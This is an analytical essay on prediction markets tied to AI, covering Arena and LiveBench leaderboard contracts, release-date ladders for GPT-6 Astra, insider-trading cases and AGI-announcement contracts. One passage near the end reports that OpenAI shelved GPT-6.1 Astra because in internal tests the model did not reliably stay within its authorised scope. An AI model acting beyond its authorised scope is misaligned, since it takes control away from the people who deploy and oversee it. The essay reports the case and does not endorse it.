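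Something similar may have happened on Arena in the spring of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and it took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's price on Polymarket rose from 54% at the start of the month to 93.5%. Yet Kalshi's contracts for April, May and June all paid out on the older model, claude-opus-4-6-thinking. Traders who bought Anthropic because of the new release picked the right company, even though the new model wasn't the one that won.

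A model also has to be listed on the leaderboard, which can happen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and led Arena by the next day. Arena lets developers test unreleased versions on its voters under code names, which is one reason a model can arrive so well prepared.

In April 2025 a paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised that practice. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and argued that a company that can test many versions and publish only its favourite will get an inflated score. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test judged by a language model, not on Arena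 itself.

Arena disputed several of the figures. It also said that any developer may test models before release, and that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so no company can advertise its luckiest private result.

Arena's reply is a good one insofar as the extra attempts only give a company more chances to get lucky. If 27 versions were equally good and each got 3,000 votes, luck alone would put the top scorer about 13 points above its true score, more than the gap between Carbon and Argon. This bonus would disappear if Arena then gathered fresh votes on the released model. But the versions will not really be equally good at pleasing voters. A company that tries 27 and releases the favourite keeps whatever real advantage it found, and fresh votes will confirm it. The resulting score accurately records voters' preferences, but it is a less reliable guide to the model's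 other abilities, because the company selected the model for pleasing voters.

### The GPT-5 trade

Raab (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* that Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 by betting against GPT-5 within hours of its release by OpenAI in early August 2025. McCoy noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He put $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be the best AI that month, and sold when other traders came to agree with him. If he made a single purchase and a single sale, the price must have roughly tripled in between.

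People who expected GPT-5 to win had most likely been looking at the wrong version of the table. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that GPT-5 with high reasoning ranked first in every category on Arena. That was the headline ranking, with style control on. The rules of Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* specify the score with style control off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led on that score. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi gave the same explanation for Gemini's lead in the betting.

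A second misreading may have added to the first. Some people believed that GPT-5 also led on the unadjusted board, and one of them linked to it in an online discussion of the essay *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. PYMNTS quotes a Kalshi user who had noticed a tie that month and could not understand why the prices were so far apart. Anyone who looked only at the "1" beside GPT-5 would have missed that a tie for first goes to the model with the higher score. Both mistakes were about the table, but the setting explains more of the evidence than the tie does.

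The mistake lasted a while. DeFi Rate reports that OpenAI's odds reached 73% on Polymarket in mid-August, and GPT-5's reached 32% on Kalshi, before Google regained the lead on both and won.

The essay about Genie at first misread Google's high price, which reflected a checkbox, as a sign that traders expected Gemini 3 to come out in August. A commenter pointed out that the existing Gemini 2.5 already led the table that would settle the contract, and the author revised the essay.

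McCoy described his method as "betting against what the other guy knows", according to *AI Models Now A New Playground For Online Gamblers* (Fabbri, 2025). By then he had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of the year and made $170,000, a margin of about 5%. His trade in August made the price more accurate, as defenders of prediction markets say informed trading does. But he didn't need to judge whether GPT-5 was a better model than Gemini, and the corrected price didn't reflect such a judgment.

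Traders seem to have paid even less attention to the rules in the year-end contract. On 28 August 2025 Kalshi had Gemini at 58%, ChatGPT at 19%, Grok at 17%, and Claude and Llama at 2% each. These add up to 98%, leaving 2% for all other outcomes, including a tie at the top, which would settle every contract No. Such a tie had just occurred. Perhaps traders expected a clear leader by December, but it seems at least as likely that most of them had not read the tie rule.

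### One company or one model

Polymarket's main contract is a bet on a company, while a Kalshi contract may be a bet on a single named model. The difference mattered in November 2026, when Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon held the top three places. A trader who bought Google on Polymarket would win whichever of the three finished first. Google was priced at 97.25% there, and Anthropic at 1.45%. A trader who bought Carbon on Kalshi needed Carbon itself to stay ahead, and could have lost to Neon, which Google had launched only on 18 November.

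The winner can also be missing from Kalshi's list. In July, September and October 2026, all of Kalshi's named-model contracts settled No because the top model was not listed. Polymarket paid out on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October. As DeFi Rate points out, adding up the prices of all the Claude models on Kalshi therefore does not give the chance that Anthropic will lead. Polymarket's contract on named models includes an "Other" option for this case.

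Contracts on named models can be very narrow. In August 2026 the two favourites in Polymarket's version were claude-opus-5-high at 53% and claude-opus-5-max at 45%, which are the same model set to think for different lengths of time. (Kalshi's contract resolved to the "max" setting.) In February, Kalshi's traders had similarly split between Claude Opus 4.6 with and without "thinking". Anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic was ahead of its rivals could have added the two August prices and got a clear answer, but traders were being paid almost entirely to predict which of the two settings voters would like better.

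### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most advanced model for general use, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and to the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic took Fable 5 out of service and restored it on 1 July, as Lance recounts. The June contracts settled on 30 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

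Anthropic's price to lead at the end of June was 89% on the day of the order, according to the price list beside Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach 1580 Coding Arena Score by December 31*, and 90% three days later, according to the list beside its *Will xAI have the best AI model for coding*. Someone who thought of the contract as a bet on Anthropic's best technology might have expected a sharp fall. But traders had little reason to panic, because an older Claude model that had won in April and May was still available, and Anthropic won again in June.

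It is less certain what happened to Fable 5's place on the leaderboard. The model had probably been listed before the order. On 11 June, contracts on the score with which "the next Claude Mythos model" would debut on Arena stood at 100% for at least 1530 and 0% for 1540, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 15 or later?*. That model was presumably Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched two days before. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 1506 in April, so a model that kept a score above 1530 should have been comfortably first. Yet Kalshi's June contract paid out on claude-opus-4-6-thinking.

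The simplest explanation is that Arena stopped ranking Fable 5 while nobody could use it. Its score could also have dropped as votes came in, or the debut contracts could have used the table with style control on. In July, Anthropic led again, this time with a model that Kalshi had not listed. This loosely fits the first explanation, since the model could have been Fable 5 after its return, but Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 that month.

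If Arena did remove Fable 5, a government order took the company's strongest public model out of the ranking on the day that decided the contract, yet the price of the company's contract barely moved. A contract on Fable 5 by name would have fallen to zero because of the same order. Neither price change would have reflected a change in what the model could do.

### LiveBench's coding average

Kalshi also sells a contract, *CODINGMODEL*, that depends on benchmark scores rather than votes. It pays on the company whose model has the highest Coding Average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on a given date, in this case 31 December 2026. The Coding Average combines scores for writing and completing code. LiveBench's organisers regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers.

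The LiveBench ranking is closer to a measurement of ability than a vote between two chat answers, but the contract's resolution rules still matter. If LiveBench corrects an error in the table on 1 January, the resolution doesn't change. But if the organisers rewrite the questions on 30 December and the order changes, the new order counts, even though the models haven't changed. Companies that tie for first split the dollar, so in a three-way tie each winning share pays 33 cents. Polymarket's contract on the same column for the end of 2025 instead gave the whole dollar to the tied company that came first alphabetically.

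An unlisted company can win here too, and then all nine of Kalshi's contracts go to zero. In late August 2026 this was a real possibility. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese business news service, gives the scores at the time:

| Model | Company | Coding Average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 85.99 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.94 | within the top six |
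| GPT-5.2 Codex | OpenAI | 83.62 | within the top six |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 82.91 | within the top six |
| Smaug-Agentic | Abacus.AI | 82.47 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 81.45 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 78.89 | 16 |

Abacus.AI had no contract on Kalshi, but its model Smaug-Agentic placed fifth. The company had built it by training Moonshot's freely available Kimi K3 a little further. Another small company could do the same with the next strong open model.

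Kalshi's traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight gave Anthropic a median probability of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%, and gave 9.5% to a company that Kalshi did not list. If the panel was right, someone who paid about 40 cents a share to bet against Anthropic could expect to make around 25 cents a share.

商傳媒 names none of the panel's eight members. It calls them experts from different fields, but its term for the group, "AI 評審團" or "AI jury", could also mean a jury made up of AI models. That reading is plausible because nine days earlier the same news service ran a story about three leading AI models disagreeing over a stock market forecast. Seven of the eight also picked the same factor as most likely to change the outcome, which looks a little like similar models given the same briefing, though eight well-informed people might also have agreed. Without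 names, methods or a record of past forecasts, the 35.0% deserves much less weight than its precision suggests.

The panel's reasoning is more useful than its number. Seven members picked the fact that OpenAI had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for programming models. They expected such a release, or a new model from Anthropic, to decide the contract. Kalshi's traders seem to have given more weight to the two-point lead that Anthropic already had. The 25-point gap could come entirely from different guesses about what OpenAI would release in four months, even if everyone agreed on how well existing models could program.

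To bring Fable 5 back in July, Anthropic had added safety filters that also block some harmless programming requests. Some experts thought Anthropic's score of 85.99 already reflected this effect. If so, a company could gain or lose first place by loosening or tightening its filters, without changing the underlying model.

The people most likely to know scores in advance are not supposed to trade. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, which lists the contract for another trading service, bars employees of the source organisation and anyone with important information that is not yet public. The second rule would exclude someone like the Hypermind participant who knew GPT-4's MMLU result months early. Anthropic traded at 62% on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, and was still near 60% eleven weeks later, after a suspension, a return and new filters.

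### How much a rank says about ability

Leaderboard prices carry some information about relative quality. Google won every monthly contract on Polymarket from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google took October. From these results alone, a reader would correctly conclude that both companies made very good chat models and that the lead passed between them. When GPT-5 topped the style-controlled board, it also topped Artificial Analysis's composite of benchmarks, though mostly by a few percentage points. Voters' preferences and test scores often put the same models near the top, but they match less well on the order of the first three, which determines how most of the contracts pay out.

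The price of a contract several months before it resolves depends heavily on which companies will release a model in time. In mid-August 2026, Kalshi's contract on the end of the year had Claude at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%. Gemini was not among the three leading prices that Lance gives. By late November, Google's models held the top three places on the leaderboard. This does not show that the August price was unreasonable, since it left a 34% chance that another company would win. But because the price depended so much on other companies' product launches, it was a poor measure of how far ahead Anthropic's technology was.

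These prices do not measure how capable the leading model is. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would not change its predictions. If every company's models became twice as useful overnight and voters' preferences between them stayed the same, neither the ranking nor the contract prices would move. The ranking and prices might also look the same if progress stopped.

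Kalshi's contract "AI capability growth before July?" pays out if any model reaches a fixed Arena score, rather than on which company leads. In April 2026, with the leader at 1506, traders gave a 46% chance of 1550 and a 30% chance of 1575. The contract tracks change over time, provided Arena keeps its scale steady by retaining older models for comparison. But the score still measures which answers voters prefer. The leader in late November, at 1539, was 33 points above April's. If both figures come from the same version of the table, voters would choose the newer model's answer about 55% of the time. That preference could reflect a small improvement or an ability to do whole categories of work that the older model could not, because many prompts are too easy to separate two strong models and a voter may not be able to tell which of two hard proofs is correct.

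The most capable system may also never appear on the leaderboard. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as too sensitive for general release and restricted it to approved organisations. In August 2026, traders on Kalshi put the chance that Mythos would be publicly released before the new year at about 17%. While the restriction lasted, a contract on the "best AI model" could not pay out on Mythos 5, however good it was.

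## Markets on when a model will be released

Traders can also bet on when a company will release a model. *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column by Drew on the technology news site The Information, reports that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Exchanges often sell a deadline ladder, which is a set of contracts on the same release with successively later dates.

The public knew GPT-6 Astra existed before trading on its release began. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published new results in mathematics from an internal version of Astra, which it called its "next major model", and Polymarket opened a ladder on the release that afternoon. Traders therefore had little reason to doubt that OpenAI could build such a system, and had to predict when the company would let the public use it. OpenAI later said that its own teams had Astra weeks before the launch.

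Traders could also bet on how good Astra would be, through a contract on whether it would debut with a score of at least 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test for AI systems. In mid-August, Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut with a Humanity’s Last Exam score* showed a price of 24 cents and $61 of trading in the previous day, and warned that the price was unreliable with so little money behind it. Trading on the release ladder had been running at roughly $12,000 a day.

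### What counted as releasing Astra

The rules of Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) set two conditions. Under the first, the model had to have "Astra" in its name, or else OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting had to confirm that it was the model from the August announcement. A product called GPT-6 would not have counted without that confirmation.

The second condition was public access. An open beta or an open rolling waitlist would have been enough, but a closed beta or any other private access would not. OpenAI also had to announce that the public could use the model, or make it available and label it clearly on its website. Official information from OpenAI was the main source, and credible reporting could supplement it.

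A separate Polymarket ladder covered the release of GPT-6. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, a model would count if it was named GPT-6 or was a recognised successor to GPT-5, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. In mid-August OpenAI had not said what name it would release Astra under. On 15 August Orrery showed the contract for GPT-6 by 15 September at 21 cents. The contract for Astra by the same date had been at 40 cents a day earlier. If OpenAI had no other candidate for GPT-6, these prices imply that a release of Astra by then had only about a 52% chance of counting as GPT-6 (0.21/0.40). This estimate is rough because the GPT-6 contract was thinly traded.

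It is harder to tell how much the name moved prices over time, because the machine-written notes that Polymarket (2026) displayed beside the GPT-6 ladder give two different causes for the same 58-point fall in the 31 August contract. One entry cites a pause for cybersecurity testing, and another cites OpenAI's failure to name Astra "GPT-6".

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", with the paid ChatGPT plans to follow "over the coming days". According to 9to5Mac, the first users were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) added "that you can't use just yet". Under Polymarket's rules this was private access, so the launch itself probably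 did not qualify.

The wider rollout began the next day. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reports that Business customers and those on the $100 and $200 Pro plans got access first, and that Plus customers, who pay $20 a month, got it a few hours later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy" rollout, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*.

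Access still depended on the user's plan. Notebookcheck reports that Plus customers could use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but not in the ordinary chat window. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* notes that Pro customers could use it in chat, where it appeared as "GPT-6 Pro". Free users had no access. A holder of No shares could have argued that a model closed to free users was not available to the general public. This argument seems weak, because the rules excluded private access but had no condition about payment, and anyone could buy a subscription.

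With 4 September as the qualifying date, the five contracts should have resolved as follows.

| Deadline | Price in mid-August | Trading by then | Outcome under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | $63,225 | No |
| 31 August | 13% | $46,116 | No |
| 15 September | 40% | $13,473 | Yes |
| 30 September | 78% | $27,965 | Yes |
| 31 October | 89% | $10,639 | Yes |

No deadline fell between the launch and the wider rollout, so the delay made no difference here. A contract with a deadline of 3 September would probably have resolved No on the day newspapers were reporting the launch.

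### Splitting the ladder into whether and when

The price of a single contract on this ladder combines two questions: whether OpenAI would release Astra at all in the period, and when. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, an October 2026 paper on Polymarket prices, show how to separate them by reading the whole ladder as one forecast of the date. Let F(d) be the price of the contract with deadline d, understood as the probability that the event happens by then. The split is

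F(d) = π × G(d)

where π is the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and G(d) is the probability that the event happens by d, given that it happens by the latest deadline. Since an event that happens by August has also happened by October, F(d) should never fall as d gets later. If some prices break this order, Fan and colleagues first adjust them to the closest set that does not. The Astra prices were already in order.

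The log score here is simply log₂ P, where P is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. If the event happens between two neighbouring deadlines, a and b, P is π × (G(b) − G(a)). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the score separates exactly:

log₂ P = log₂ π + log₂ (G(b) − G(a))

The first term scores the forecast of whether the event would happen, and the second scores the forecast of when. If the event doesn't happen by the last deadline, the timing term is zero and the score is log₂ (1 − π). The Brier score doesn't separate this way, which is one reason Fan and colleagues chose the log score.

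For Astra in mid-August, π was 0.89. The qualifying release fell between 31 August and 15 September, and traders had given that interval a probability of 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27. Given a release by the end of October, the probability of that interval was 0.27/0.89, or about 0.30. The score is therefore

log₂ 0.27 = log₂ 0.89 + log₂ 0.30

−1.89 = −0.17 − 1.72

Nearly all of the loss came from the date. That doesn't mean that traders knew nothing about the date, because anyone who has to spread probability over five intervals will lose something on timing. Fan and colleagues compare the timing score with that of a forecast that has the same π but assumes the same chance of the event on every remaining day. If t is the day of the forecast and D is the last deadline, this reference is

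F(d) = 1 − (1 − π)^((d − t)/(D − t))

Counting from 14 August, it assigns the correct interval a probability of about 0.24, conditional on a release by the end of October, which makes its timing score −2.06. Traders scored about a third of a bit higher. Either they had some idea of the date or they were slightly lucky, and one ladder on one day is not enough evidence to tell which.

Here, "whether" means whether OpenAI would release Astra by 31 October, not whether the model had a particular capability. OpenAI already had the model, so π and G(d) both depended almost entirely on the company's plans. On a ladder that opened before anyone had built the system, π would also include the chance that training succeeded, so a reader could learn more about capability from it.

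A release date can be a poor guide to a model's capability. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that preliminary tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused some internal work on Astra while it tightened its controls. This was evidence that the model was more capable than outsiders might have thought, but also a good reason to expect a later release. If prices on the ladder fell in response, someone watching only those prices might well have concluded that Astra had technical problems.

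The profit on a trade divides in the same way as the score. For one Yes share with deadline d, bought at the price F(d),

profit = G(d) × (Y − π) + Y × (y − G(d))

Here y is 1 if that contract resolves Yes and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for the contract with the latest deadline. A trader who paid 40 cents for the 15 September contract made 60 cents. By this formula, about 5 cents came from being right that OpenAI would release Astra, and about 55 cents from being right about when. A trader who paid 13 cents for the 31 August contract gained less than 2 cents from being right about the release and lost nearly 15 cents from being wrong about its timing.

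### One eighth of the information

Fan and colleagues applied the method to Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. They collected 338 ladders, of which 282 had enough recent prices to score, and scored each of these on every day that it qualified. Compared with the reference forecasts, prices carried an average of 0.25 bits per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. Timing therefore made up 13% of the information. That figure is uncertain because the ladders came from only 45 conflicts or storylines, and the uncertainty interval for the timing gain includes zero.

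Almost all of the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. On days when π was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the constant daily chance did. Before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders were wrong about the date in both directions. On 14 January they gave a 78% chance of a strike by the end of that month, and on 27 February they gave a 7% chance of one by the next day.

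The Astra ladder had a similar weakness. One way to read a date from a ladder is to take the first deadline priced at 50% or more. In mid-August that was 30 September, 26 days after the qualifying release. Fan and colleagues applied this method to prices from one day before each of 50 geopolitical events. The ladder gave a date in 42 cases, and the median date was 18 days too late. In the other 8, no deadline had reached 50%. The Astra error is more understandable because those prices were about three weeks old when the release came.

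These results cover geopolitical events only, and AI releases may well differ. Predictability varied widely even within the study. One day beforehand, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but only 32 cents for military strikes. Fan and colleagues also looked at 51 central-bank decisions for comparison, whose dates everybody knew in advance, and the outcome favoured by the market was correct in all of them. A product launch seems closer to a diplomatic meeting than to an air strike, because a company has to prepare customers, partners and web pages, and has little to gain from complete surprise. Timing might then account for more than an eighth of the information in release contracts, but this is a guess until someone runs the same calculation on many such contracts.

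The method can already be used to read a release ladder. Suppose that on 14 August someone wanted the chance that OpenAI would release Astra within a week. The nearest contract covering the whole week was priced at 13%, but it ran to 31 August, ten days too long. If the daily chance is constant between deadlines, the ladder gives about 6% for the week. In the geopolitical data, Fan and colleagues treated a probability of 50% or more as a warning of an event within seven days. Warnings from whole ladders were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for those from single contracts, but whole ladders missed more events.

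### Clues about a launch

Traders in release markets look for signs that a company is preparing to release a model. In April 2026, the price of a contract on GPT-5.5 being released by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, links the rise to a leak from the Codex tool. The contract for 30 April rose from 89% to 98.9%. Traders were already fairly sure of a release that month, so the leak mostly changed their estimate of the date. A model's name in software suggests that engineers are connecting the model to a product, but it isn't evidence of how well the model works.

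Executives' remarks can have the same effect. In August 2025 traders gave OpenAI a 75% chance of releasing GPT-5 by Sunday 10 August. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the rise in the odds to Altman's appearance on a podcast, his posts on X and leaks to the press. OpenAI released GPT-5 that week.

Past gaps between releases suggest roughly when the next model will come out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and the GPT-5.6 family in July, according to Polymarket's notes. A trader who assumed another gap of two or three months would have expected the next flagship in September or October, and would have been about right without knowing anything about Astra. Event dates can narrow the estimate. For example, Polymarket's notes on its later GPT-6.1 Astra contract list a developer conference among the things to watch.

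How a company usually stages its releases matters most when a deadline is close. GPT-5.6 had also gone to a limited group first, as 9to5Mac notes, and Plus customers had waited longer than Pro customers for earlier models. A trader who remembered this would have known not to assume that OpenAI would announce a model and make it generally available on the same day.

Some contracts also depend on how the company describes its model. Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* counted only models that OpenAI described as among its most capable. In May 2026 the prices were 17% for 31 May, 83% for 30 June and 94% for 30 September, so traders evidently expected a launch in June. If Polymarket's notes are right that GPT-5.6 came out in July, and no other model qualified first, the 30 June contract resolved No.

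Forecasters can legitimately use all of these clues, and doing so makes the market price more accurate. The main link between a release and capability is indirect. Companies rarely launch a flagship that is worse than its predecessor, so readers can infer from a release that the developer had something it thought worth selling. Readers had already learned this about Astra on 1 August.

### Trading by insiders

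The people best placed to predict a model's launch work for the company releasing it. OpenAI has fired an employee over trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, says that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information on markets such as Polymarket. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use such information for personal gain. The company did not disclose the trades, so it is not publicly known whether they involved a release date.

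The same Wired report, excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, cites an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on account age, trading history, bet size and other factors. These signs justify suspicion, but an outsider who opens a new account and bets heavily on a rumour would show the same ones. Large purchases from new accounts before GPT-5 prompted similar speculation.

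The best-documented case involves an AI developer's employee, but his bets weren't about an AI model. On 27 May 2026 American prosecutors and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts, brought parallel cases against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer. He allegedly used unpublished data from Google's "Year in Search" to bet on which people would rank highest, risking about $2.7 million and making about $1.2 million, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026). WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) reports that he allegedly bet first on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when the internal figures changed. If the allegations are true, he read the resolution source before Google published it, so he didn't have to predict what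 people would search for.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave, called using confidential information to bet a serious breach of its policies, and said it was working with law enforcement. Polymarket said it had also cooperated with the authorities. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. Prosecutors argue that people who obtain valuable confidential information through a position of trust may not trade on it for their own benefit. That would presumably also cover a laboratory employee who knew a launch date.

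Prediction markets have not always discouraged such trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative. Such bets do make the price a better forecast of the resolution. But an employee who knows only the launch date can add no information about capability, unlike the Hypermind participant who knew GPT-4's score.

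It is also unclear how much outsiders can learn by watching for insiders. Fan and colleagues found a small group of large accounts that made money on timing more consistently than luck would explain. But given current prices, recent buying by these accounts, new accounts or the largest traders did not help predict whether a geopolitical event would happen within days. A trader who profits from good timing therefore did not necessarily know the date.

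### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 4 September, while OpenAI was extending access to GPT-6 Astra, Polymarket opened a set of markets with different deadlines for the release of the model's successor. *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) requires a publicly available OpenAI model with "Astra" in its name and a version number of 6.1 or higher. A day later, the listed probabilities were 29% for release by 31 October and 74% for release by 31 December. Only $1 had been traded, so these figures were closer to placeholders than to forecasts.

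OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to release it in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). With the release shelved, the 31 October contract was likely to resolve No.

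The model existed, but OpenAI could not yet get it to respect limits reliably enough to sell it. That No would therefore reflect a real problem with the technology, but a reader would learn this from the news report, not from the contract. Someone who saw only the No might suppose that OpenAI had failed to improve on GPT-6 Astra in time. The No would be consistent with a large improvement in capability, a small one or none, and the contract would have resolved the same way if the training had failed or OpenAI had delayed the release for marketing reasons.

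A No can even be evidence of greater capability. Suppose a reader thinks a company's next model is equally likely to be a large advance or a small one. The company would release a small advance on time with probability 0.6, but a large one with probability only 0.4, because a more powerful model needs longer safety tests. By Bayes' rule, a No then raises the probability of a large advance from 50% to 60%. If the two release probabilities were swapped, the same No would lower it to 40%. Readers need to know how the company decides what to release before they can tell which way to revise their beliefs, and they can't learn that from the contract.

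This contract also depends on the model's name. The rules exclude OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna lines and their successors, so if the company corrected GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour and sold it as a new version of Sol, the contract would resolve No. It would resolve Yes if the company made a minor update to the existing GPT-6 Astra and called it 6.1.

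## Questions settled by what a developer says about itself

A company has to at least let people use a product to settle a release contract, but it can settle some other questions with a statement alone. The best known concern whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Less well-known ones concern what level of danger a developer will assign to its own models.

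### The announcement contracts

Polymarket has offered an AGI contract for each year since 2024. The current one, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, pays out if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. Polymarket will rely primarily on official information from OpenAI or its representative, but will also use a consensus of credible reporting. The rules don't define AGI or mention a test, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the claim.

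Bets that OpenAI would not announce AGI have paid off so far. The 2024 contract, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, drew $907,000 in trading and resolved No. The most successful wallet listed beside it made about $47,000 on the No side. The 2025 contract also resolved No, after Yes shares had fallen to a tenth of a cent. Octagon AI, a site that publishes machine-written commentary on Kalshi's markets, lists No results for Kalshi's equivalent contracts in both years.

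Prices for 2026 have stayed low. In late 2025, prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, according to The Information. Octagon AI's figure for Kalshi dates from around the end of February. The next two prices in the table come from Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and the last comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

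| Date | Exchange | Chance of an announcement before 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | 11% to 15% |
| About the end of February 2026 | Kalshi | 16% |
| 25 April 2026 | Polymarket | 19% |
| 18 May 2026 | Polymarket | 14% |
| Early June 2026 | Polymarket | 12% |

Very little money backed the Polymarket figures. Open orders in April totaled about $8,600, so one determined trader could have moved the price by several points. Total trading had reached only $78,000 by early June. When the price was 14%, Polymarket displayed a note attributing the other 86% to OpenAI's decision to avoid formally declaring AGI. If that explanation was right, traders were mostly forecasting what OpenAI would say publicly.

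Kalshi's prices for later years fit this reading. Around the end of February, they were 16% for an announcement before 2027, 28% before 2028 and 48% before 2030. These prices imply a 14% chance (0.12/0.84) of an announcement in 2027 if there has been none by then, and about 15% a year for 2028 and 2029 on the same basis. A nearly constant annual chance would suit an event that depends on whether an executive chooses to make an announcement. If it depended mainly on the technology, one would expect the chance to climb as the systems improved. Other explanations are possible. Traders don't like to lock up money until 2030, which lowers the later prices. And if nobody knows whether OpenAI would ever make such an announcement, each year without one makes it seem less likely that it would, which offsets some of the technical progress.

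*Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, would resolve Yes only if OpenAI stated "on release" that GPT-5 had achieved AGI. Press releases, blog posts and statements from key executives all counted. The question resolved No on 8 August 2025, the day after the launch. Its criteria included a typical definition of AGI, as a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but GPT-5 could have met that definition in full and the question would still have resolved No unless OpenAI made the claim at launch.

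### What Greg Brockman said about Astra

OpenAI came much closer to an announcement when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended the briefing with the phrase quoted in that headline.

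A trader holding Yes shares had a reasonable case. A company's president is an official representative on any ordinary reading, and he was speaking at a company event about a company product. The rules don't require an announcement to be formal or written. Some of the press also reported his statement as a claim of success, and Polymarket's rules allow for credible reporting. Constantin (2026) put the claim in the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

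The case for No seems stronger. Brockman presented his view as personal, and a president's own opinion is not obviously a company announcement. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Someone who wanted to announce it would have said yes. OpenAI's written materials, the best candidate for "official information", contain no formal claim either, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, also distinguishes Brockman's opinion from the company's position.

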